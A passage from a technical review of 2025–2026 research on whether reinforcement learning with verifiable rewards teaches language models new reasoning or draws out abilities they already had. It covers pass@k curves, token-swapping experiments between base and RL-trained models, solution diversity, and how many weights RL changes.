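$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{faulty reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

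where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the model reasons correctly 20% of the time, and that $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning gets −0.36. The theorem needs only that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. It explains how RL makes good solutions more common, but they must already appear in the samples, so it is compatible with the elicitation view.

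Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the successful solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after they removed questions that the base model could guess without reasoning, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the RL model. These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes come from sound reasoning. The AIME24 sample is too small to show which model has wider coverage, and the verdicts in the stricter comparison depend mostly on a small judge model, which could favour the style of RL-trained models.

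Pass@k also rewards variety. A model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 80% at any $k$, while one that solves each problem on 2% of attempts scores 2% at $k=1$ and 99.4% at $k=256$. Few users would prefer the second model, despite its higher score at large $k$. Yue and colleagues tried to remove this effect by raising the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. The RL model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lost variety seems to explain some of the gap, although random word choice isn't the same as variety in methods.

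### Problems gained and lost during training

Total pass@256 can fall even when a model solves new problems, if it loses more problems than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for newly solved problems by tracking each problem individually in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, with 8 rollouts per problem, and tested it on AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. Across the three benchmarks, the base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and had solved 711 at least once.

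After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 problems at least once. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model could solve. This pattern fits the falling curves that Yue and colleagues found. If the gains are real, though, it doesn't fit their claim that RL adds no solvable problems.

Many of the gains could be luck. If a problem's true success rate never changed and two batches of 256 attempts produced one correct answer between them, that answer would be equally likely to fall in either batch, so a single new success is weak evidence. If the two batches produced five correct answers, all five would fall in the second batch only about 3% of the time. Of the 70 problems gained by epoch 2, 27 had at least two correct answers and only 3 had at least five. Another 256 attempts by the unchanged base model would show how many of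 the 265 problems it solves by luck alone.

The evidence for the losses is stronger. The base model answered 91 of the 152 lost problems correctly at least twice, and 32 of them at least five times.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, meaning continued training on problems where the measure of interest can no longer improve. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1/8, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about $10^{-15}$, so more training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. The training still concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already samples most. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, it may then stop using rarer approaches that other problems need. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

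The researchers tested this explanation by restricting updates to problems the model had solved a particular number of times out of 8. When they trained only on problems it had failed in all 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training only on problems it had solved more often could lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

This experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. Ordinary GRPO subtracts that average, so the model would learn nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong. Here, the model learned which answers to avoid without ever seeing a correct one. As the wrong answers became less likely, other answers became more likely, in line with the model's existing preferences. That looks more like elicitation than learning a new method.

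A model can also fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it. If it has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail eight times in a row about 87% of the time. Much of this training set may have consisted of problems the base model could solve, but only rarely.

In a milder version of the same idea, Chen and colleagues gave most weight to problems with few successes and none to problems solved in at least 4 of 8 rollouts. Their model matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, while ordinary GRPO fell below it on MATH-500 (93.0% against 96.2%) and AIME 2025 (46.7% against 53.3%). Its pass@1 was about 2 points lower than GRPO's on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Every figure comes from a single training run of a 7B model. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports better pass@k from a method that relies mainly on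 penalising wrong answers. Some of the narrowing is evidently due to the training recipe rather than to RL itself.

Another approach is to add a few teacher-written solutions to RL training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared plain RL with a three-stage cycle on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. They first drew 256 samples per problem to find the problems that the current model could barely solve or could not solve. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 of these for a short round of SFT, and GRPO followed. They ran the cycle three times. Plain RL lowered the base models' average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the cycle raised it by 9.8 points.

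The teacher's solutions may have introduced methods that RL alone would not have found, or they may mostly have changed how the models searched. The second seems more likely, because a few dozen examples can hardly teach much mathematics, and the teacher was instructed to check its work and try several approaches. If the examples mostly changed the search, the base model's pass@256 is a poor measure of the most it could do with knowledge it already had.

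### The multiplicative barrier

A model that learns from its own successes can also come to solve problems on which it had none. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain this with what they call the multiplicative barrier. As in the earlier example of a 20-step solution, when all $M$ steps must be right and they succeed independently, their chances multiply:

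$$P(\text{solution}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{M} P(\text{step } j)$$

A model that gets each step of a 40-step problem right 80% of the time solves the problem with probability $0.8^{40}$, or about 0.013%. It has a 3% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, and would need about 5,200 attempts for a 50% chance. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the probability of solving the problem in one attempt rises to $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%, and pass@256 is practically 100%.

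RL never had to reward a solution to the long problem itself. The barrier is probably lower in real mathematics than in this calculation, because a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on four invented notations for algebra, including a simplified Enigma machine and a set of knitting instructions. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then gave them chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. On that group, the average success rate rose to about 60%. A model that fails 128 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, but a rise from there to 60% is far too large to be sampling noise.

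Accuracy on the separate steps also predicted accuracy on the whole chain, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96, which supports the claim that better steps caused the gain. However, average reward on the single operations started near zero in training, so the models may have been learning unfamiliar rules or the required answer format, not only sharpening skills they already had. Some skills also got worse, especially in the Llama and Gemma models, which again shows that RL can improve average performance while models lose the ability to solve particular problems.

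Wang and colleagues count a newly solvable problem as a new capability. Someone who uses that term only for new elementary skills could accept all their data and still call the result elicitation. Researchers can better control which skills a model has at the start by using synthetic tasks with fully known training data.

### What happens to the range of solutions

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether a model finds one solution or fifty different ones. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) counted the different solutions. They drew 256 answers per problem from base, RL, SFT and SFT-then-RL models, separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones, and grouped answers by how many short runs of characters they shared. The table shows the average number of groups per problem for correct and incorrect answers. AMC23 is a maths competition easier than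 the AIME, and HumanEval is a coding test.

| Test and model size | Answers | Base | RL | SFT | SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, 1.5B | Correct | 4.4 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| AIME24, 1.5B | Incorrect | 88.2 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 22.6 |
| AIME25, 1.5B | Correct | 4.4 | 2.3 | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| AIME25, 1.5B | Incorrect | 97.1 | 41.1 | 67.2 | 16.5 |
| AMC23, 1.5B | Correct | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 16.8 |
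| AMC23, 1.5B | Incorrect | 52.3 | 21.0 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| HumanEval, 7B | Correct | 23.6 | 5.8 | 48.9 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval, 7B | Incorrect | 54.4 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 3.5 |

RL on the base model cut the number of incorrect groups by about half or more. It also cut the number of correct groups, even though RL models give more correct answers in total. SFT raised the number of correct groups on every test. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches new solution strategies and RL then removes wrong ones, which would explain why developers often use SFT before RL.

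The evidence that RL narrows the range of solutions is stronger than the evidence that SFT adds new strategies. SFT could increase the number of groups of correct solutions just by producing more correct answers, without any new method. Similar text is also only a rough sign of a similar method, since two solutions can express the same idea in different words. On HumanEval, SFT reduced the number of groups of incorrect paths from 54.4 to 8.4, although the team describes it as preserving them.

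To examine the individual steps, the researchers next split every answer into sentences, used an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, and sorted the vectors from all four models into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster became a node in a graph, with a link wherever one kind of sentence followed another. Most nodes got few visits, and the number fell roughly exponentially from the most visited node to the least.

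RL made this fall-off about 2.5 times steeper, while SFT reduced it to about a third of its original rate. RL models therefore pass repeatedly through a small set of common steps, while SFT models spread their reasoning over many. The base model's graph had separate communities of nodes with few links between them. After RL, a few hubs connected most of the graph, whereas after SFT, links ran throughout it. Both methods increased the share of small loops, which may reflect going back to check earlier work.

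Answer length could explain some of this contrast, because distilled models tend to write much longer answers, which gives them more chances to visit unusual nodes. The released models also differed in their training data. When the team ran its own SFT on a small public dataset with one solution per problem, the 1.5B models still showed the pattern, so DeepSeek's huge dataset alone is less likely to have caused it. However, the RL and SFT models were still not trained on the same problems.

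The 1.5B model in the last column also bears on whether longer RL training expands what a model can solve. It comes from *ProRL*, a 2025 paper in which Liu and colleagues argued that longer training does. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new reasoning patterns after RL but also some loss of pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few kinds of task and stopped too early.

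In the group counts, this long training barely changed the variety of correct solutions on AIME24 (22.2 before and 22.5 after) but halved it on AIME25. Long RL therefore doesn't always narrow a model's solutions, although the overtraining experiment shows that it can when the model keeps practising the same 7,500 problems. ProRL started from a model already distilled from R1's traces, so its results are about RL after SFT and are weaker evidence of what RL can get from a base model alone.

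All these studies used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with known answers. In 2026, much stronger systems from leading laboratories solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the limits of a 7B model probably don't apply to AI in general. Those results don't isolate RL's contribution, because the systems also had better base models, far more computing power for each problem, and in some cases many agents working together and software to check proofs. Measuring RL's contribution would require comparing each system with its own base model, given the same tools and number of attempts.

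## Swapping tokens between the base and the RL-trained model

Pass@k compares models by their final answers, so it can't show where in a solution RL makes a difference. Researchers can look for these points by giving the base and RL-trained models the same unfinished solution and comparing their next-token probabilities. Where the two differ, they can insert one model's token and have the other continue the solution. Several teams ran this experiment in 2026. In most of their tests, a base model came close to the RL model's accuracy when the RL model supplied less than a tenth of the tokens. This fits the view that RL mostly elicits existing abilities, although the experiment still relies on the fully trained model to choose those tokens.

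### How many token choices RL changes

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B solve AIME problems, then checked what the base model would have predicted at each position. One version came from DAPO and the other from SimpleRL-Zoo. The team measured the gap between the models with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token after the same text, and $m = (p+q)/2$ is their average, then

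$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The value is zero when the models assign identical probabilities and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. With only two possible tokens, the divergence is 0.02 if the base model splits the probability 60/40 and the RL model 40/60, and 0.37 if the splits are 90/10 and 10/90.

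Before comparing the models, Meng and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of each distribution, because they sampled answers that way. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%, only that token remains and the divergence is zero, even if one model gave it 75% and the other 99%. The cut hides some changes, but the overall pattern was the same when the team used estimates of the full distributions.

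The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty and a looser clipping limit, which lets the model move further from the base model. It also raised accuracy much more than SimpleRL did.

To see whether SFT has the same effect, the team trained the same 32B base model for five epochs on 42,000 reasoning traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SFT changed many more positions than RL did, by larger amounts and throughout the answer. However, the SFT model learned to write like R1, while the RL models trained only on their own text, so some of the gap probably comes from the difference between R1's style and Qwen's.

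Even where RL changed the probabilities a lot (a divergence above 0.1), it rarely promoted a token that the base model had rated very unlikely. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, the two models had the same top token. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues point out that these rare promotions may still matter. At DAPO's rate, an answer with 400 high-divergence positions would contain about 20 of them.

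The changes were most common near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and became slightly more common again at the end, where it presents the result. The word at a position was a poor predictor of whether the probabilities there had changed. For example, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at changed positions, but the probabilities had hardly moved at most of its occurrences.

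### Swapping in both directions

These measurements show where the models differ, but not whether the differences matter for accuracy. Meng and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model writes and the RL model intervenes:

1. Both models read the problem and the text so far, and the program computes the JS divergence between their next-token probabilities.
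2. If the divergence is above a threshold (between 0.03 and 0.1 for the Qwen models), the program draws the next token from the RL model. Otherwise, it draws from the base model.
3. The program adds the token to the text that both models read, and repeats the process until the answer ends.

In the reverse direction, the RL model generates the text and the base model supplies the replacement tokens. The team also limited the number of swaps, after which the main model finished alone. The table shows how many swaps it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy, counting only swaps that changed the token.

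| Test | RL model | Direction | Share of tokens | Swaps per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | SimpleRL | Forward | 3.86% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME24 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 5% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME24 | DAPO | Forward | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME24 | DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME25 | SimpleRL | Forward | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | over 14% |
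| AIME25 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.73% | 31 | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME25 | DAPO | Forward | 6.47% | 230 | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME25 | DAPO | Reverse | 9.89% | 181 | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of forward swaps and fell with the number of reverse swaps. No single swap was decisive. Most of the tokens that the base model inserted in the reverse test looked reasonable, but together they erased the gain from RL. On AIME25, accuracy even fell slightly below the base model's, so some of the damage may come from mixing text from two models rather than from losing what the model learned through RL.

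Some recovery in the forward test is guaranteed. With a low enough threshold, the RL model would choose the token wherever the two models differed, and the mixture would simply be the RL model. Meng and colleagues prove a version of this for KL divergence. The KL divergence between whole answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each position. A swapped position contributes nothing, and an unswapped one contributes at most the threshold $\varepsilon$, so

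$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{mixed}} \,\|\, P_{\text{RL}}) \le \varepsilon \times (\text{expected number of unswapped positions})$$

With a threshold of 0.03 and 1,000 unswapped positions, the bound is 30, which is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy. The main finding is that so few swaps were enough to achieve it.

### Choosing where to swap

A follow-up from the same group, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), compared rules for choosing which tokens to replace. All the rules recovered the RL model's accuracy on AIME24 with between 5% and 30% of tokens replaced, while accuracy rose much more slowly with random replacement. The best rule replaced a token the base model had drawn only if the RL model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. This rule needed about 10% of tokens replaced, while choosing positions by KL divergence took more, and by the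 base model's entropy more still.

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 1.1 when three tokens share it equally. Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, identified high-entropy tokens as forks where the solution could go several ways. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, report that Wang's team matched ordinary RL training by updating the model only at these forks. In finished models, Akgül and colleagues found that the base model's entropy was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high where RL had changed the top token as it was elsewhere. But Meng and colleagues found that DAPO also overturned some predictions the base model had been confident about.

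The follow-up study attributes the sparsity to the size of the training signal, which is small for tokens the model already gives a high probability. Even a mild filter that kept the model from sampling its least likely tokens during RL lowered the final accuracy. But the signal in SFT shrinks in the same way, so this alone can't explain why RL changes fewer positions than SFT. The source of the text probably matters more, because a teacher's solutions contain many more tokens that the model gave a low probability than its own samples do.

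### What the swapped tokens do

The swaps could work because RL only made the base model's likely answers likelier, because it taught the model a useful opening, or because it made the model stop and check more often. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested these explanations on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO and no SFT. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

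Their program uses the RL model's top token whenever the two models' top tokens differ, with no threshold, and otherwise samples from the base model. The RL model supplied 4.0% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%. The recovery rate was 90.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH500, the recovery rate was between 87% and 107% for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

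To test the first explanation, Zhang and colleagues used power sampling, a method that Karan and Du introduced in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). It draws whole answers $y$ in proportion to a power of their probability under the base model:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

Under power sampling, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens each token choice without regard to what follows. No program can list every possible answer, so power sampling writes a draft in blocks and repeatedly proposes changes, accepting or rejecting each at random in a way that favours more probable text. If RL only sharpened the base model's distribution, this method should do about as well. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH500 without further training.

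In Zhang and colleagues' tests, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH500. On the 120 AIME problems, the 4B model's scores work out to about 10.9% with power sampling, 9.9% with ordinary sampling and 11.7% when always taking the top token. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repeated text is predictable and so has a high probability. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The team tried only one power and one output limit, so other settings might do better on long problems.

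The team then tested particular words. Every answer produced with token swaps began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, so they forced the base model to start with that word and let it generate the rest without intervention. In other tests, they inserted "Wait" or "Re" (the start of words such as "Re-examining") by fixed rules. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

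| Method on the 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 35.0 |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's top token at disagreement positions | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Force "Wait" when a new section follows a formula | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Force both "Wait" and "Re" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Raise the logit of "Re" by 4 | 8.5 | 24.2 |
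| Use the RL model's top token at disagreement positions | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

"Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain, but the exact figure is uncertain. "Alright, I" is even closer to the RL model's opening but recovered only 17%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. The word may also help simply by stopping the base model from continuing the chat template instead of solving the problem, as it seemed about to do in the 43% of swapped answers where "Alright" replaced "Assistant".

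The later swaps added another 5.2 points, more than half of the total gain. Using the base model's own top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit comes from the RL model's particular choices rather than from avoiding a bad random draw.

Forcing the base model to reflect made its answers worse. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL model uses the word nearly as often. A fixed rule can't distinguish good reasoning from bad, so it interrupts both equally. The team did not test a rule that kept only the RL model's own "Wait" tokens, so how much well-timed pauses help remains unknown.

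Opening and pause words were a small part of what the RL model supplied. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 swaps that changed the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, 11.8% involved mathematical formatting, 2.2% numbers, and 2.1% opening or pause words.

### An example from AIME 2025

Problem 4 asks for the number of pairs of integers $(x, y)$, each between −100 and 100, that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, so every solution has the form $(-2m, 3m)$ or $(3k, 4k)$, where $m$ and $k$ are integers. There are 67 pairs of the first form and 51 of the second. The pair (0, 0) is counted in both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

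The base model failed all 16 attempts, while the RL model succeeded 15 times and the mixture 10 times. In one of the mixture's answers, the RL model chose 84 of the 2,085 tokens. After the answer reached a total of 118, the base model's top token would have started a new section. The RL model's top token was "Wait", and the answer continued with the question of whether the two families overlapped. The base model wrote most of the check that followed, found the shared pair and subtracted it.

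This looks like a clear case of elicitation, because the base model could do the check once something prompted it. But only two of the base model's own 16 attempts ended at 118, the answer this check would have corrected, and its most common answer was 168. So the other swaps in the mixture's answer must also have helped, by getting it as far as the right two counts.

Swapping in a token that prompts a check doesn't always fix the answer, either. In a 2024 problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, swapping in "Wait" led the mixture to check whether the diagonals had to lie along the axes. They don't have to, but the solution still assumed they did, and its answer was wrong.

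### More problems solved than either model alone

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the AIME test with at least 256 attempts per problem, the mixture did better than the RL model.

| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Token swaps | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as in the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found. At that point, the mixture leads the RL model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). It also leads the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7), but that lead could be chance. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar, with the mixture at 72.5%, the base model at 68.3% and the RL model at 66.8%.

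Using the RL model to write 92% of the answers in full and the base model to write the rest gave the same pass@1 as swapping tokens, but only 61.5% at 256 attempts, so the benefit came from mixing the models within each answer. The swapped answers were also more varied than the RL model's, with 9.7 different openings in 16 attempts against 3.2. The RL model's token choices therefore seem to be useful without the full loss of variety that normally comes with them. Each method had the same number of attempts but not the same computing power, because token swapping runs both models at every token.

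These results weaken one argument that RL only elicits abilities the base model already has. An RL model's pass@256 may be no higher than its base model's because its loss of variety cancels out the gain from useful new choices. The results don't prove that the mixture finds solutions the base model could never reach, since the base model's failure in 256 attempts is weak evidence of that.

### How much 250 tokens can carry

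Meng and colleagues conclude that the better solutions were already accessible to the base model and that RL steers it towards them. The low number of swaps doesn't establish this. The mixture's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so swapping 4% of them means about 250 choices per answer. The RL model uses all of its layers to compute each choice from the whole problem and everything written so far. Even if each choice were between only two candidates, 250 choices could carry up to 250 bits of information, while specifying one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers takes only about 10 bits.

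The RL model rarely picks a token that the base model ranks low. But a sequence made entirely of the base model's second most likely tokens can still be one that it would almost never produce. If the base model gave each of 250 such tokens a 30% chance, the chance of drawing all of them would be about $10^{-131}$. This isn't the base model's chance of solving the problem, because many other sequences would lead to the same answer.

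A modest share of well-placed tokens can bring in knowledge from outside the base model, as an experiment with a larger model shows. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-8B in thinking mode intervene while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base wrote. When the larger model supplied about 13% of the tokens, average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, above the 43.4% scored by the 0.6B model's own post-trained version. Few people would infer from this that the small base model already had the larger model's ability.

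Placement mattered in this experiment too. Taking 4% of tokens from the helper, where the models differed most, gave 29.1% accuracy, while taking 25% at random positions gave 26.4%. Shen and colleagues also found that a third of the supplied tokens they could classify were planning words such as "so", "let" and "but", compared with 1.9% in the base model's ordinary text. They left out every word that was neither on their planning list nor part of a calculation, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that most swaps only change the wording.

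### Swaps with an SFT model

If token swaps also worked with SFT models, their success with RL models would show little that is specific to RL. Meng and colleagues measured how far SFT had shifted the token probabilities, but swapped tokens only with RL models. The closest result for SFT comes from Shen and colleagues, who used Llama-3.1-8B as the writer and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the helper. DeepSeek made the helper by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on R1's traces. Taking about 20% of the tokens from the helper recovered about 91% of the gap in pass@8.

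So a base model can also recover most of an SFT model's advantage from a minority of tokens. The share is larger than the 2% to 8% in Meng and colleagues' forward swaps with RL models, but within the 5% to 30% required in the follow-up study, depending on the rule. The studies used different models and scores, and the RL models hadn't learned from a stronger teacher. A fair comparison would apply one swapping rule to RL and SFT versions of the same base model, trained on the same problems, and plot accuracy against the number of swaps.

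### Training only at uncertain positions

Akgül and colleagues asked whether a model could learn the right choices without a full RL run. They first swapped tokens on MATH500, with both models always choosing their most likely token. Replacing the base model's token wherever the RL model's differed, at 1% to 4% of positions, reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly. This was bound to happen, because replacing every differing token produces the same text the RL model would have written. In a more informative test, they used the RL model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2. One 7B model still matched its RL version, and the other models improved.

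The base model's own uncertainty thus gives a good idea of where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues found the same, but none of their rules could supply the right token without the RL model. Akgül and colleagues' method, ReasonMaxxer, learns the token choices from the base model's own successes and failures. The base model attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and the method keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong answers. It then trains on those 1,000 rollouts once, with the loss

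$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in D} A \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; 0.2 \sum_{t \notin D} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of high-entropy positions, $A$ is the rollout's advantage, and the method averages each sum over its positions. The first term makes the choices in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. The second keeps the model close to the base model at all other positions. Training changes only added weights, which make up less than 1% of the model's total.

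The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests, with the estimated training cost in brackets. Open-Reasoner-Zero is another public set of RL models.

| Base model | Before training | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 ($200) | 24.6 ($1,200) | 28.2 ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.0 ($600) | 48.5 ($6,300) | 47.2 ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 40.9 ($5,737) | 43.6 ($103,000) | 44.0 ($25) |

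This is better evidence for elicitation than the swaps are, because no stronger model is involved and a model can hardly learn much mathematics from 50 problems. Akgül and colleagues call the method free of RL, which is true only in a narrow sense. It samples the model's own answers, checks them and computes the same advantage as GRPO, but it omits the repeated cycle of sampling and updating. It resembles one round of GRPO applied to selected tokens.

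The RL scores in the table may also be too low. SimpleRL's 32B model scored 6.7% on AIME24 in this study but 25.5% in Meng and colleagues' tests, and its base model scored 1.7% and 8.2%, respectively. The two teams used different prompts and sampling settings. An RL model for Qwen3-4B scored 74.6% on MATH500 but only 5.0% on the easier of the two competition tests, where its base model scored 21.6%. That looks more like a problem with the test than a lack of skill. ReasonMaxxer may have benefited from training on answers to the same style of prompt that the tests used.

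One comparison within the study avoids these problems. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method raised the MATH500 score from 29.8% to 50.2%. Training only on the correct rollouts, which amounts to SFT on the model's own solutions at the chosen positions, raised it to 39.8%. About half the gain therefore came from making the choices in wrong answers less likely, a training signal that SFT on correct solutions lacks.

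## How each method changes the weights

Researchers can also compare SFT and RL by subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones. RL usually changes far fewer weights than SFT does, and changes them by much less. Much of this difference comes from rounding and from the small learning rates that developers use in RL. Experiments that train only a handful of parameters give better evidence on whether RL elicits abilities the model already has.

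### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten released models with their versions from just before RL training. A weight counted as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, including 86.0% for R1-Zero, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Six of the ten models had learned from fixed sets of better and worse answers, with methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization). The other four had sampled their own answers, and 68.5% to 86.0% of their weights were unchanged.

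The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices in every layer. The updates also had almost full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and an update can have high rank even if it changes few weights. For example, an update to only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes at most 0.1% of the entries but can have the full rank of 1,000.

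The team tested whether the unchanged weights mattered by retraining the starting model and updating only the weights that had changed in a finished run. With PRIME, an RL method that also scores intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the ordinary one 69.8%. 90.5% of the two models' weights matched to within 0.00001. Updating the other weights was evidently unnecessary, although the team could identify them only after a full run.

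Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on text from other sources left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without).

### A stricter count

A fixed tolerance is a poor test for very small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, though the model stores a different number. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, therefore used a relative tolerance. They call a weight unchanged if

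$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

Most released models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Any two different bfloat16 numbers differ by more than the test's tolerance, so the test is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits match. The table gives some of the results.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Weights unchanged |
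|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek's R1 distillation | SFT | 2.8% |
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | DeepScaleR | RL | 53.8% |
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | ProRL, second version | RL | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner, SFT stage | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner, SFT stage | Klear-Reasoner | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues' thinking SFT model | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues' RL model | RL | 68.3% |
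| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL | RL | 91.7% |

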